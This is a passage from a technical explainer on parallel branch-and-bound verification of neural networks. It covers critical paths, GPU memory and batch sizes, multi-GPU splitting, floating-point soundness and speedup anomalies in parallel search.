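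Switching to a linear-programming solver does not avoid the problem. *Linear programming is log-space hard for P* (Dobkin, Lipton and Reiss, 1979) showed that a computer with very little working memory can translate every problem in P into a linear program, which makes linear programming P-complete. This matters for bound propagation because, as Xu and colleagues note, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program when the intermediate bounds are fixed and the verifier has not split any neurons. However, the theorem is about arbitrary linear programs, and those from a shallow network have a layered form that may be easier.

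The chain of gradient steps is long, but it delays only one subproblem. Other workers, or other slots in a GPU batch, can tighten the bounds of other subproblems at the same time if the search has produced enough of them.

### Levels of the search tree

A verifier normally bounds a subproblem before splitting it, because the bound shows whether a split is necessary and the accompanying neuron ranges help to choose which neuron to split. So a child has to wait for its parent, and the search can go down only one level at a time. VeriStable, the verifier presented in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024), works this way. Each round processes up to n open subproblems in parallel, and each one that remains open adds one level to the tree. The next round starts when all the subproblems in the current round have finished. Duong and colleagues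 accept the wait because they take roughly equal time.

This dependence is weaker than the one between layers, because a verifier can split before computing the bounds that show whether it has to. Four workers could have bounded all four phase combinations of the toy network at once and proved y ≤ 0.4 in one step instead of three. The critical path therefore depends on the search procedure as well as the query. Xu and colleagues mention using a GPU batch this way, where n subproblems can deepen the tree below a single leaf by log₂ n levels.

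The work needed to skip levels grows quickly with the number skipped. Suppose one of the two children closes at every split. An ordinary search then bounds 20 subproblems to get through ten levels. If 1,024 workers bound every phase combination of ten neurons at once, they get through the same ten levels in one step, a speedup of 20 at an efficiency of 2%. They also have to choose all ten neurons from the bounds of one subproblem, while the ordinary search can make each choice with fresh bounds. If the early choices are poor, the remaining tree is larger.

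### Conflicts and cuts

Most subproblems in a search are independent, but some verifiers use results from one branch to shorten others. When a verifier closes the subproblem "neuron 3 on, neuron 5 off, neuron 8 on", it has found a conflict, a combination of phases that no counterexample can have. This conflict doesn't help elsewhere in the same tree, because every other branch differs in at least one of the three phases. But if the verifier can show that part of the conflict, say "neuron 5 off, neuron 8 on", is enough to rule out a counterexample, it can close any other subproblem with those two phases without computing a bound.

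The verifier can also turn a conflict into a cut, an extra linear inequality that tightens the relaxation. If a₅ and a₈ are 1 when their neurons are on and 0 when they are off, the shortened conflict becomes (1 − a₅) + a₈ ≤ 1. *BICCOS*, the algorithm in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives its cuts from subproblems the search has already verified, so it can apply them only to later subproblems.

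Parallel workers miss some of these savings. VeriStable, the verifier from Duong and colleagues, collects the conflicts from a round after all its subproblems have finished and uses them from the next round on. If the first of 100 subproblems in a round could have ruled out ten others, VeriStable still processes those ten, while a sequential search would have skipped them.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, measured how much time a verifier saves by reusing conflicts learned in earlier queries. A conflict remains valid if the input region shrinks, since a smaller region cannot contain a counterexample that the larger one did not. They added conflict reuse to Marabou and tested it on 491 queries about a controller for spacecraft docking. Each query ran for up to five seconds. If time ran out, Marabou halved the input region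 and passed the conflicts it had learned to both halves. Reuse cut the mean time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a factor of 1.92. But the halves can inherit conflicts only after the attempt on the undivided region has run. Someone with many idle machines could start the halves immediately, but would lose that benefit.

A similar trade-off arises in their other timing experiment, which searched for the largest perturbation that leaves an image classifier's answer unchanged. The usual method is binary search, which tests one radius per query and uses the result to choose the next. Letting queries inherit conflicts from earlier queries with larger radii reduced the mean time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. With seven machines, one could test seven radii at once and shrink the interval by a factor of eight per round instead of two, but none of those seven queries could inherit conflicts from the others.

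The best evidence on how much learned facts limit parallelism comes from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Modern solvers rely heavily on learning new clauses from old ones, often hundreds of thousands of them, until they reach a contradiction, which proves that the formula has no solution. In the parallel track of a 2011 competition, the best solvers were on average only about three times faster on 32 cores.

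Katsirelos, Sabharwal and colleagues (2013), in *Resolution and Parallelizability*, looked for the cause of limited parallel speedup in the proofs. They recorded which earlier clauses each learned clause depends on. A proof's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent clauses, and no number of processors can derive that proof in fewer steps. A typical proof also had bottlenecks, levels with a single clause on which all deeper clauses depended, so no processor could go further until one of them found that clause.

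They then took 154 proofs from a sequential solver and asked how fast different numbers of processors could reproduce each one if the processors knew the whole proof in advance and never had to wait for communication. For one planning problem, with a proof of roughly 100,000 clauses, the speedup was almost perfect up to about 64 processors and stopped growing after 1,024. Across the whole set, efficiency fell sharply beyond 128 processors. One cryptographic proof could be reproduced at most 100 times faster, and reaching that speedup took more than 1,024 processors.

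A proof's ideal speedup on 1,024 processors correlated only loosely with its real speedup on eight cores (0.51), and its depth alone correlated less (0.25). Katsirelos and colleagues studied only the proofs that current solvers find, and they suggest looking for solvers that find proofs with more parallelism, even if those solvers are slower on a single core.

How far this carries over to neural networks depends on how much a verifier relies on learning. If it learns nothing, each leaf of its tree closes because of its own bound, so the longest chain is the path from the root to the deepest leaf, and there are no single-clause bottlenecks. A verifier that learns, like VeriStable or the modified Marabou, can have such bottlenecks to the extent that it uses earlier conflicts to close subproblems. In the experiment on perturbation sizes, Marabou recorded an average of 107 conflicts per task,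 but inherited conflicts closed a subproblem or fixed a phase only about eight times. This dependence is much weaker than in a SAT proof, where every learned clause follows from earlier clauses.

### The critical path of a whole query

Learned facts change how many subproblems a search has to visit, but a worker without them can still go ahead. The other three kinds of waiting cannot be skipped in the ordinary search, and they multiply:

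T∞ ≈ D × k × t,

where D is the number of levels in the tree, k is the number of gradient steps per subproblem and t is the time for one bounding pass with its gradient. The number of layers enters through t, which grows roughly like L² if the verifier recomputes every intermediate bound and like L if it keeps them.

Take a tree with 21 levels, ten gradient steps per subproblem and 0.01 seconds per pass, so that each subproblem takes 0.1 seconds. The critical path is 2.1 seconds. If the tree is full, with every subproblem above the last level splitting in two, it contains 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 subproblems and keeps one worker busy for 58 hours. If instead one child closes immediately at every split, the tree has the same depth but only 41 subproblems. Assuming that workers go through the tree level by level and lose no time on communication, the times are:

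| Workers | Full tree, time | Speedup | Efficiency | Lopsided tree, time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 hours | 1 | 100% | 4.1 s | 1 |
| 2 | 29.1 hours | 2.0 | 100% | 2.1 s | 1.95 |
| 1,024 | 206 s | 1,020 | 99.6% | 2.1 s | 1.95 |
| 65,536 | 4.7 s | 44,620 | 68% | 2.1 s | 1.95 |
| 1,048,576 | 2.1 s | 99,864 | 9.5% | 2.1 s | 1.95 |

For the full tree, the total work divided by the critical path is about 100,000, so extra workers stay useful up to about that number. For the lopsided tree, that ratio is 41/21. A lopsided tree with D levels has 2D − 1 subproblems, so its speedup is (2D − 1)/D, which is below 2 for any depth and any number of workers. The toy proof of y ≤ 0.4 has this shape with D = 3, so its speedup is 5/3.

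A longer computation at the root raises the minimum running time further. If the root takes 100 gradient steps instead of ten, it needs 1 second, and the critical path grows from 2.1 to 3 seconds. During that first second, the other workers have no subproblems to process, although they might help with the matrix multiplications.

Even with the full tree, some workers are idle at the start. Each level at most doubles the number of open subproblems, so a search must split at least log₂ p levels before all p workers have something to do. For 1,024 workers, this takes ten levels, or one second in the example. The workers bound 1,023 subproblems in that second but could have bounded 10,240. This loss hardly matters in a search that lasts 206 seconds. But if the query needs only those 1,023 subproblems, the search ends after that first second, and the speedup is 102 instead of 1,024.

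GPU batches fill up in the same way. The batch of 400 that Xu and colleagues use for their smallest network cannot be full until the tree is nine levels deep, and their program runs smaller batches until then. On the easiest set of queries for that network, batching reduced the mean time from 94.08 to 11.86 seconds, a factor of about 8. The searches averaged 2,589 branches, which a perfectly balanced tree could fit into 12 rounds, so batching could in principle have cut the number of rounds by a factor of about 200. Either the trees were far from balanced or a large batch takes much longer than a single subproblem, and probably both.

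The serial steps therefore limit the speedup on easy queries. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, queries on the certified convolutional network took an average of 1.9 subproblems each, so the search tree would have offered almost no work to divide among a thousand workers.

Hard queries are different, because phase splitting limits how lopsided a large tree can be. Each path from the root fixes a neuron at most once, so a query with U unstable neurons has at most U + 1 levels. One more unstable neuron can double the total work, but it adds at most one level, or 0.1 seconds in the example, to the critical path. (Input splitting has no such cap, since a verifier can keep halving the same range.)

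Xu and colleagues' searches averaged 96,755 branches on the hardest queries for their smallest network. The network has 3,172 ReLUs, so even if all of them were unstable and a tree of that size were as deep as possible, it would average about 30 subproblems per level. A more balanced tree would average thousands. A few dozen workers would therefore have enough to do for most of such a search, and the time would depend mainly on the total number of subproblems and how many the hardware can process at once.

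## How many subproblems fit in a GPU's memory?

The number of subproblems a GPU can bound at once depends on how much memory each one takes. For a small digit classifier, tens of thousands should fit on an ordinary GPU. For one convolutional network with 34,688 neurons, a recent verifier runs subproblems in batches of five.

### What the GPU has to hold

The weights take up the same space for any batch, because every subproblem uses the same network. Almost everything else grows with the batch.

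The backward pass of bound propagation writes each quantity it bounds as a linear function of the neurons in the current layer. The coefficients form a matrix with one row per quantity. Each subproblem needs its own matrix because neuron phases and ranges differ between subproblems. Bounding the output takes one row per output constraint, such as "the score for 7 exceeds the score for 1". Bounding a hidden layer takes one row per neuron in that layer, so the matrix is often much larger.

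The third item is the slope variables. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, who adapted a GPU verifier to run on two cards, give their size as

layers × output constraints × batch × neurons per layer.

Their main test network classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels and has six hidden layers of 256 neurons. With nine output constraints (one for each wrong digit) and four bytes per number, the sizes are:

| Data | Numbers | Memory |
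|---|---|---|
| Weights, one copy for the whole batch | 531,000 | 2.1 MB |
| Coefficients for the output bound, at the input layer | 9 × 784 | 0.03 MB per subproblem |
| Coefficients for the bounds of one hidden layer, at the input layer | 256 × 784 | 0.8 MB per subproblem |
| Slopes for the output bound | 6 × 9 × 256 | 0.06 MB per subproblem |
| Separate slopes for the bound of every hidden neuron | 15 × 256 × 256 | 3.9 MB per subproblem |

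Vorobyov and Ilyushin put the weights at about 1.5 MB, but the difference is too small to matter here. The 15 in the last row is the number of pairs consisting of a hidden layer being bounded and an earlier layer with slopes. Upper bounds need their own coefficients and slopes, which can double these figures.

Tuning the intermediate bounds separately for every subproblem would therefore take about 70 times as many slopes as tuning the output bound alone. By default, auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN, tunes only the last layer's bound, according to its *Bound Options* documentation.

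### From 0.37 MB per subproblem to a full card

Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of branch-and-bound on this network with two batch sizes. Memory use peaked at 211.7 MB for a batch of 512 and at 1,537.3 MB for a batch of 4,096. Each additional subproblem therefore took

(1,537.3 − 211.7) / (4,096 − 512) ≈ 0.37 MB,

on top of a fixed 22 MB or so.

They attribute nearly all of the peak to slope variables. The slopes for the output bound take up only 0.06 MB, so the rest is presumably the data needed to tune them. A typical gradient method stores each variable, its gradient and two running averages, and every split produces two children to bound. That would take about 0.44 MB, which is close to the measured value.

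If memory use keeps growing at this rate, a card with 24 GB can hold about 65,000 subproblems. This estimate extrapolates to a batch 16 times larger than any they tested, and two measurements can't show whether the growth is linear. In another of their experiments, the software reserved 15% more memory than its peak use, and a similar overhead would reduce the estimate to about 56,000.

The estimate applies only to this network and these settings. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tested a small transformer with only 0.3 MB of weights, and its search peaked at 1,020 MB of memory after processing just 78 subproblems. For an image classifier with 100 labels and about 95 MB of weights, the slope variables took more than 4 GB before the first split. The number of labels may be part of the reason, since ruling out 99 wrong labels takes 11 times as many output constraints as ruling out the nine in a 10-label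 classifier.

### When a larger batch stops helping

Xu and colleagues recommend a batch size n that fills the GPU's memory, and they say this makes the search up to n times faster. It can be n times faster only if a batch takes no longer than a single subproblem. That is roughly true for small batches, which leave most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle. Once all the units are busy, the time a batch takes grows in proportion to its size.

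Suppose that a bounding pass takes 10 milliseconds plus 0.01 milliseconds per subproblem. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Batch | Time per pass | Subproblems per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 100 |
| 100 | 11 ms | 9,091 |
| 1,000 | 20 ms | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 110 ms | 90,909 |
| 65,000 | 660 ms | 98,485 |

Increasing the number of subproblems in memory from 1 to 1,000 makes the search 500 times faster, but going from 10,000 to 65,000 makes it just 8% faster and uses six and a half times as much memory.

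The best measurements of running time against batch size come from a different branch-and-bound problem, fitting a regression model that may use only a few of its 1,000 variables. In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), running time at first fell almost in proportion as the batch grew. It levelled off at about 1,000 subproblems per batch for linear regression and about 33,000 for logistic regression. The paper attributes the plateau partly to the hardware and partly to the search, which does not always have enough open subproblems to fill a very large batch.

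A GPU can saturate long before its memory is full. *Accelerated Fourier SAT (AFSAT)* (2026) describes a program that looks for solutions to logical formulas by running many gradient searches at once on a GPU. The program completed the most searches per second when the batch filled 0.1% to 1% of the memory, and larger batches sometimes slowed it down. At the peak, the batch was close to twice the size of the GPU's cache, a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. When the data no longer fits in the cache, these units spend more time waiting for the main memory.

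On a 24 GB card, 1% is 240 MB, or about 600 subproblems of the digit classifier. A verifier does different calculations, mostly large matrix products that reuse each number many times, so its peak may come when much more of the memory is in use. Still, the example shows why filling the memory is a poor way to choose a batch size. A better way is to time a few sizes on the actual network, which takes minutes.

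*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from neural networks. It compares a new verifier with an older one that bounds one subproblem at a time on each GPU. On convolutional networks, where the two search in nearly the same way, the new verifier with batching and four GPUs was 11.5 times faster on the queries that both solved. When each ran on one GPU without batching, it was only 1.1 times faster. Batches of up to 400 subproblems therefore brought roughly a tenfold speedup, far less than 400-fold.

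### Where the other subproblems wait

A hard search can have many more unresolved subproblems than fit in a batch. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN keeps a set of these subproblems and removes up to B of them each round. De Palma and colleagues' verifier picks the B subproblems with the lowest bounds, splits each one, and bounds the 2B children together.

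The waiting subproblems can stay in the computer's main memory, and each can be reconstructed from a list of its phase decisions. At one byte per neuron, each list takes 1.5 KB for the digit classifier, so a million subproblems take 1.5 GB. But a verifier saves time by starting each child from the values already tuned for its parent, as De Palma and colleagues do. Saving the output slopes as well raises the total for a million subproblems to about 57 GB.

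The list of open subproblems grows by one whenever a split leaves both children open, so it can eventually fill any memory. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced an algorithm that stops searching when the list reaches a set maximum length, even if it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample. A complete verifier thus needs enough memory, as well as enough time, to reach an answer.

Some programs write to disk instead. In *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) measured what share of an input region violates a property. This is harder than finding one counterexample because the search has to resolve every branch. Their program bounds a whole level of the tree at once on a GPU. On three ACAS Xu networks, it took between 4 hours 35 minutes and 12 hours 21 minutes, and they attribute much of that time to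 writing partial results to disk.

### Splitting one verifier across two GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing the data between GPUs when one has too little memory. Both come from the training of large models. All their experiments used two GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

The first method, tensor parallelism, divides the computation between two GPUs. Each GPU stores half of a layer's neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. It computes its half of the coefficient matrix, and the two GPUs add their partial results at the end of each pair of layers. This saves almost half of the memory on each GPU because both the weights and the coefficients are split.

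However, computing good ranges for the hidden neurons would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step of the backward pass. Vorobyov and Ilyushin avoided this exchange by using interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value of each neuron, inside the divided layers. They illustrate the loss of precision with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. If y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of y₁ and y₂, which are both −2 to 2, so it gives a range of −4 to 4 for the sum.

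Interval arithmetic is exact for the first hidden layer, but the error grows with each later layer. With two hidden layers, the bounds matched those from a single GPU to seven decimal places. With four, they were off by between 2.5 and 5.6, and with six by as much as 792. The bounds were still valid, but a bound that is 792 too low is unlikely to prove anything about a digit classifier. The branch-and-bound search would need extra splits to compensate.

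The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Each of the two GPUs stores half of every weight matrix. Just before processing a layer, the GPUs exchange halves so that both have the full matrix, and they delete the half they received once the layer is done. Each GPU performs the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, so the bounds are bitwise identical. Both GPUs still store the coefficient matrices and slope variables at full size.

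| What the GPUs divide | Network | One GPU, peak MB | Two GPUs, peak MB on each | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | One hidden layer of 262,144 | 26,826 | 13,513 | −50% |
| Weights, no branching | 4 layers of 4,096 | 3,800 | 2,527 | −34% |
| Weights, no branching | 4 layers of 8,192 | 14,759 | 9,782 | −34% |
| Weights, no branching | 8 layers of 4,096 | 16,726 | 10,232 | −39% |
| Weights, branch-and-bound | 6 layers of 256, batch 512 | 211.7 | 215.7 | +2% |
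| Weights, branch-and-bound | 6 layers of 256, batch 4,096 | 1,537.3 | 1,541.4 | +0.3% |
| Weights, branch-and-bound | Medium residual network, batch 64 | 960 | 930 | −3% |
| Weights, solved at the root | Large residual network | 4,610.6 | 4,641.5 | +0.7% |

The 50% memory saving comes from a network with a single very wide hidden layer, for which the method loses no precision. The error of 792 comes from the six-layer network, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not report how much memory the method saves there.

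Dividing the weights helps only if they take up much of the memory, which in these tests meant layers of at least 4,096 neurons and no branching. In branch-and-bound on the small network, the weights made up less than 1% of the peak, and the buffers for exchanging them took up more memory than the method saved. (Both setups processed the same number of subproblems in these runs, unlike in an earlier comparison that had suggested a misleading 27-fold advantage.)

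More GPUs would bring diminishing returns. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak for d layers of width h on P GPUs as

h² × (d/P + 1 + C)

numbers, where C is the number of full coefficient matrices in memory at once. One GPU needs (d + C)h². With eight layers and C = 4, two GPUs save 25%, eight save 50%, and no number of GPUs can save more than 58%. The formula is rough: for four layers it predicts savings of at most 20%, whereas they measured 34%.

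When slope variables fill a GPU's memory, a simpler option is to divide the subproblems among several GPUs. Each set of slopes belongs to one subproblem, so every GPU can keep a full copy of the network and process its own share. For the digit classifier, the copy takes up about 2 MB, and two GPUs hold twice as many subproblems as one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list dividing the slope variables and the input region among GPUs as the next steps. Neither helps when a single subproblem is too large for one GPU.

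### Batches shrink as networks grow

Deng and colleagues' settings show how quickly the batch can shrink. Their verifier, FocusBranch, checks whether an image classifier gives the same answer when an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. A digit image has 784 pixels, so there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of them. Each subproblem covers many of these choices. In a "concrete" subproblem, certain pixels are specified as changed and the remaining changes can fall anywhere, while in a "super" subproblem, a larger set of pixels must contain a certain number of the changes.

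| Networks | Neurons | Batch of super subproblems | Batch of concrete subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 384 to 1,536 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Convolutional | 3,604 to 4,852 | 400 | 200 |
| Largest convolutional | 34,688 | 5 | 5 |

The machine had four 80 GB GPUs, so even if each had run its own batch, the machine would have processed only 20 subproblems of the largest network at a time. That network has seven to ten times as many neurons as the other convolutional networks, but its batch is 80 times smaller.

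FocusBranch uses fixed slopes, so slope variables can't explain the drop. It does recompute the intermediate bounds of every subproblem, which requires coefficient matrices whose size grows with the product of two layer widths. Such a matrix takes 0.26 MB for two layers of 256 neurons and 200 MB for layers of 10,000 and 5,000 neurons, so a network about 30 times as wide needs roughly 760 times as much memory per subproblem.

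Deng and colleagues list the batch sizes without saying how they chose them, so some may have nothing to do with memory. The matrices are the same size for both kinds of subproblem, but the concrete batch for fully connected networks is five times as large as the super batch, so a batch of 800 can't have come close to filling the GPU's memory.

The largest network was also the slowest to verify. FocusBranch verified eight of nine images against changes to three pixels in an average of 793 seconds, compared with 8 to 13 seconds for the three smaller convolutional networks trained on the same digits. The small batch is only part of the reason. The verifier also had to rely heavily on a mixed-integer solver because the bounds were looser.

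Older verifiers used batches of a similar size. De Palma and colleagues used between 100 and 1,600 subproblems per batch, depending on the experiment. In one comparison on a single GPU, they bounded 300 subproblems at once for a network with 3,172 ReLUs and 200 for networks with 6,244 and 6,756. When their program also updated the intermediate bounds, it computed up to 45,000 bounds at once.

### Trading time for memory

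A verifier can reduce the memory per subproblem in several ways, but most of them make each subproblem slower to bound. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how busy the GPU's arithmetic units already are. If each subproblem takes a third more computing time, doubling a batch of five can still be worthwhile because it can nearly double the throughput, while doubling a batch of 10,000 in the invented example raises throughput by only 5%, which is too little to make up for the extra time.

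To compute the gradient of the bound with respect to each slope, a program normally stores the coefficients from every layer of the backward pass. To save memory, it can discard most of them and recompute them when needed, which takes about one extra pass per gradient step. In training, computing the gradient takes about twice as long as the forward pass. If the ratio is the same for the backward pass here, recomputing makes each step about a third longer.

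A verifier can save memory by chunking, which means bounding a layer's neurons in groups instead of all at once. Bounding 10,000 neurons in ten groups of 1,000 reduces the 200 MB matrix to 20 MB. The groups have to run one after another, but little time is lost if each still keeps the GPU busy. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, documents a setting for this in α,β-CROWN. The setting defaults to a billion, which in practice leaves chunking off.

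The verifier can offload data from the GPU to main memory between rounds. At 25 GB per second, copying the 1.5 GB for a batch of 4,096 takes 0.06 seconds each way. In the invented example, ten gradient steps on that batch take 0.51 seconds, so copying everything in and out adds at most 24% to the round's time, and less if the GPU computes while it copies. Using a disk ten times slower than main memory would make the round take more than three times as long.

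auto_LiRPA can save memory by making all the neurons in a layer share one set of slopes when it tunes their bounds. For the digit classifier, this shrinks the slopes for intermediate bounds by a factor of 256, from 3.9 MB to about 15 KB. According to the documentation, the bounds become slightly looser. A program could also store slopes only for unstable neurons, which loses no precision and saves most of the space when few neurons are unstable.

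Computing the intermediate bounds only at the root removes the largest coefficient matrices from the rest of the search, but loosens the bounds. For the network with 6,244 ReLUs, De Palma and colleagues found that this increased the average number of subproblems from 15,750 to 43,953 but reduced the average time from 248 to 230 seconds.

### Lower precision and valid proofs

Storing each number in fewer bits saves memory without adding steps. Ladner and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN can run with 64-bit or 32-bit numbers. Switching from 64 to 32 bits roughly doubles the number of subproblems that fit, and 16 bits would double it again.

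But a computer rounds the result of almost every operation, and fewer bits mean larger errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 with 64-bit numbers but 0 with 32-bit numbers, because the 32-bit format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. In the usual 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 − 2,048 also gives 0. The order of operations matters too, since subtracting first gives 1 in each case. A GPU may add the terms of a matrix product in a different order from another processor, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

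A small rounding error can lead a verifier to a false proof. If the true lower bound is −0.0001 and rounding raises it to 0.0001, the verifier closes a subproblem that may contain a counterexample. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents methods that efficiently find cases where two verifiers gave wrong guarantees. Using 64 bits makes such errors much rarer but doesn't rule them out.

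A verifier can avoid false proofs caused by rounding errors by keeping track of the rounding. GPUPoly, the program in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), replaces every coefficient with an interval guaranteed to contain the exact value. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and adds a margin for the different orders in which a machine might sum the terms when it runs the network. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. It also prevents GPUPoly from using the standard matrix libraries that hardware makers have optimized for years. A pair of 32-bit numbers takes as much space as one 64-bit number, so switching from 64-bit numbers to 32-bit intervals saves no memory, but it makes the proofs safe from rounding errors.

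A verifier has to account for rounding only in the final pass that closes a subproblem and in the intermediate bounds that pass relies on. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune the slopes in low precision without risking a false proof. If a subproblem takes ten gradient steps and the final pass takes three times as long as one step, the total time rises by about 30%. The final pass needs no gradients, so it can run in smaller chunks, and most of the search keeps the larger batch that low precision allows.

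## Why can extra workers slow a search down, or speed it up by more than their number?

Adding workers to a branch-and-bound search changes the order in which it visits subproblems, which can change how many it has to visit. Suppose the left half of a search tree has 1,000 subproblems and no counterexample, while the right half has a counterexample at its tenth subproblem. A single depth-first worker that starts on the left finishes that half before moving to the right, so it visits 1,010 subproblems to find the counterexample. If a second worker starts on the right half at the same time, the search ends after 10 steps. This is 101 times faster because the two workers together visit only 20 subproblems.

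If the counterexample is instead in the tenth subproblem of the left half, one worker finds it in 10 steps, and adding a second worker gives no speedup.

A speedup greater than the number of workers is called superlinear. It is possible here only because the single worker searched in an unlucky order. Had it alternated between the two halves, it would have found the counterexample in 20 steps, and two workers would have been only twice as fast. One worker can always imitate p workers by taking turns at their tasks, which takes at most p times as many steps. Measured in steps, p workers are therefore never more than p times as fast as one worker searching in the best order, though nobody knows that order in advance.

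Speedup anomalies arise when workers process different subproblems at the same time. *Parallel Branch and Bound and Anomalies* (Trienekens, 1989) points out that a faster processor doesn't cause them, because it visits the same subproblems in the same order. Splitting the arithmetic of a single bound among several workers doesn't cause them either, as long as the result is the same.

### A search that a third worker makes slower

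The classic analysis, *Anomalies In Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (Lai and Sahni, 1984), studies searches for the solution with the lowest objective value. Each subproblem has a lower bound on the value of any solution inside it. In every round, p workers split the p open subproblems with the lowest bounds. Once the search has found a solution, it discards all subproblems whose bounds are no lower than that solution's value.

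Lai and Sahni proved that adding workers can multiply the number of rounds by any factor. In their construction for two and three workers, every subproblem has the same bound, equal to the value of the best solution, so the bounds don't help decide which to split first. The root has three children, X, Y and B. Splitting X and Y produces only one open subproblem, C, which leads straight to the best solution. Splitting B opens three useless chains of 28 subproblems each.

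| Round | Two workers split | Three workers split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | Root |
| 2 | X and Y | X, Y and B |
| 3 | B and C, which gives the solution | The first subproblem of each chain |
| 4 to 30 | | The rest of the chains |
| 31 | | C, which gives the solution |

With two workers, B and C are the only open subproblems in round 3, so the search finds the solution just as it opens the chains and can discard them immediately. With three workers, the search opens the chains one round earlier, which leaves C and three other subproblems for three workers. If every tie is broken against C, the search doesn't process C until the chains end. Lengthening the chains increases the slowdown without limit.

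A single worker that also puts the chains ahead of C needs 89 rounds: four for the root, X, Y and B, 84 for the chains and one for C. Three workers are still almost three times as fast as this single worker. The slowdown looks so large because two workers happened to get a speedup of about 30.

Superlinear speedups can also be arbitrarily large, because an extra worker may find a good solution early enough for the search to discard a huge subtree. Both proofs need subproblems whose bounds equal the best cost. If only the best solutions have such bounds, Lai and Sahni show that n workers never need more rounds than one worker and are never more than n times faster. In that case, every search must split all the subproblems with bounds below the best cost. One worker splits only those, and n workers split at least one of them per round.

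### How often anomalies occur

Lai and Sahni also simulated parallel searches on random instances of two standard problems: choosing the most profitable set of objects within a weight limit (the knapsack problem) and finding the cheapest round trip through a set of cities (the travelling-salesman problem).

| | Knapsack, 50 objects | Knapsack, 100 objects | Travelling salesman, 20 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
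| Instances | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| Mean rounds, one worker | 363 | 2,814 | 3,974 |
| Mean speedup, 2 workers | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| 8 workers | 4.66 | 6.47 | 7.85 |
| 16 workers | 5.97 | 10.58 | 15.26 |
| 64 workers | 7.23 | 19.35 | 51.13 |
| 512 workers | 7.26 | 27.06 | 177.46 |
| Instances with anomalies | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The knapsack speedups level off because of the critical path. The search tree has one level per object, and the averages stop falling at 50 and 100 rounds.

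All six anomalous instances had at least one superlinear step, where doubling the workers more than halved the rounds. Only one also slowed down when it had more workers. With 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 workers, it took 7,510, 513, 3,346, 1,174, 527 and 552 rounds. Going from one worker to two cut the rounds by a factor of 14.6, and going from two to four raised them by a factor of 6.5. As in the construction with X, Y and B, the slowdown followed a lucky result, and every run with more than one worker still took fewer rounds than the run with one.

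How often anomalies occur also depends on which solutions the search accepts. Li and Wah (1984), in *How to Cope with Anomalies in Parallel Approximate Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, found that anomalies were infrequent when the search had to find the best solution, but frequent when it could accept one close to the best.

### Search orders that prevent slowdowns

Li and Wah (1986), in *Coping with Anomalies in Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, worked out when parallel search is guaranteed not to be slower than sequential search. If the program ranks subproblems and always takes the highest-ranked open ones, two conditions are enough in the basic case of finding an exact best solution:

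- The program never ranks a child ahead of its parent.
- No two subproblems have the same rank.

Most search methods already meet the first condition. A program can meet the second by breaking ties by the subproblems' positions in the tree, for example from left to right. In every round, at least one worker then splits a subproblem that a single worker would also have split, so the parallel search can't take more rounds than a single worker would.

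This guarantee only covers comparisons with one worker. A ranking that puts B's chains ahead of C meets both conditions, but the search still takes 31 rounds with three workers and only 3 rounds with two.

A later paper, *Computational Efficiency of Parallel Combinatorial OR-Tree Searches* (Li and Wah, 1990), compares three common search orders. Breadth-first search, which goes through the tree level by level, is the conservative choice because extra workers never increase the number of rounds and p workers are never more than p times faster than one. Depth-first search is "adventurous" because it can give a superlinear speedup but risks a slowdown when approximate solutions are allowed. Best-first search, which takes the lowest bound first, stays close to a linear speedup over the widest range of worker numbers, though it usually needs more memory.

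Programmers can also preserve the sequential search order by assigning one thread to follow it while the others work elsewhere in the tree. *Replicable Parallel Branch and Bound Search* (2017) describes a program that does this. The parallel run was no slower than the sequential one on any benchmark instance with a non-trivial running time.

### Workers that do not run in step

In Lai and Sahni's model, all workers start each round together. On real machines, a worker usually takes a new subproblem as soon as it finishes the last one, so small differences in timing can change the search order from run to run.

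De Bruin, Kindervater and Trienekens (1995), in *Asynchronous Parallel Branch and Bound and Anomalies*, proved that the same two conditions on the ranking also prevent slowdowns here, again in the basic case. They call a subproblem primary if the sequential search would split it. Under these conditions, some worker is always working on a primary subproblem, and the search can stop once none are left. The parallel search therefore takes at most as long as a sequential search on the slowest machine, plus the time that machine needs to split one subproblem.

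The words "slowest machine" matter in practice. De Bruin and colleagues report experiments in which several equally fast workstations, sometimes joined by a much slower one, solved travelling-salesman problems. Each range covers the fastest and slowest of several runs:

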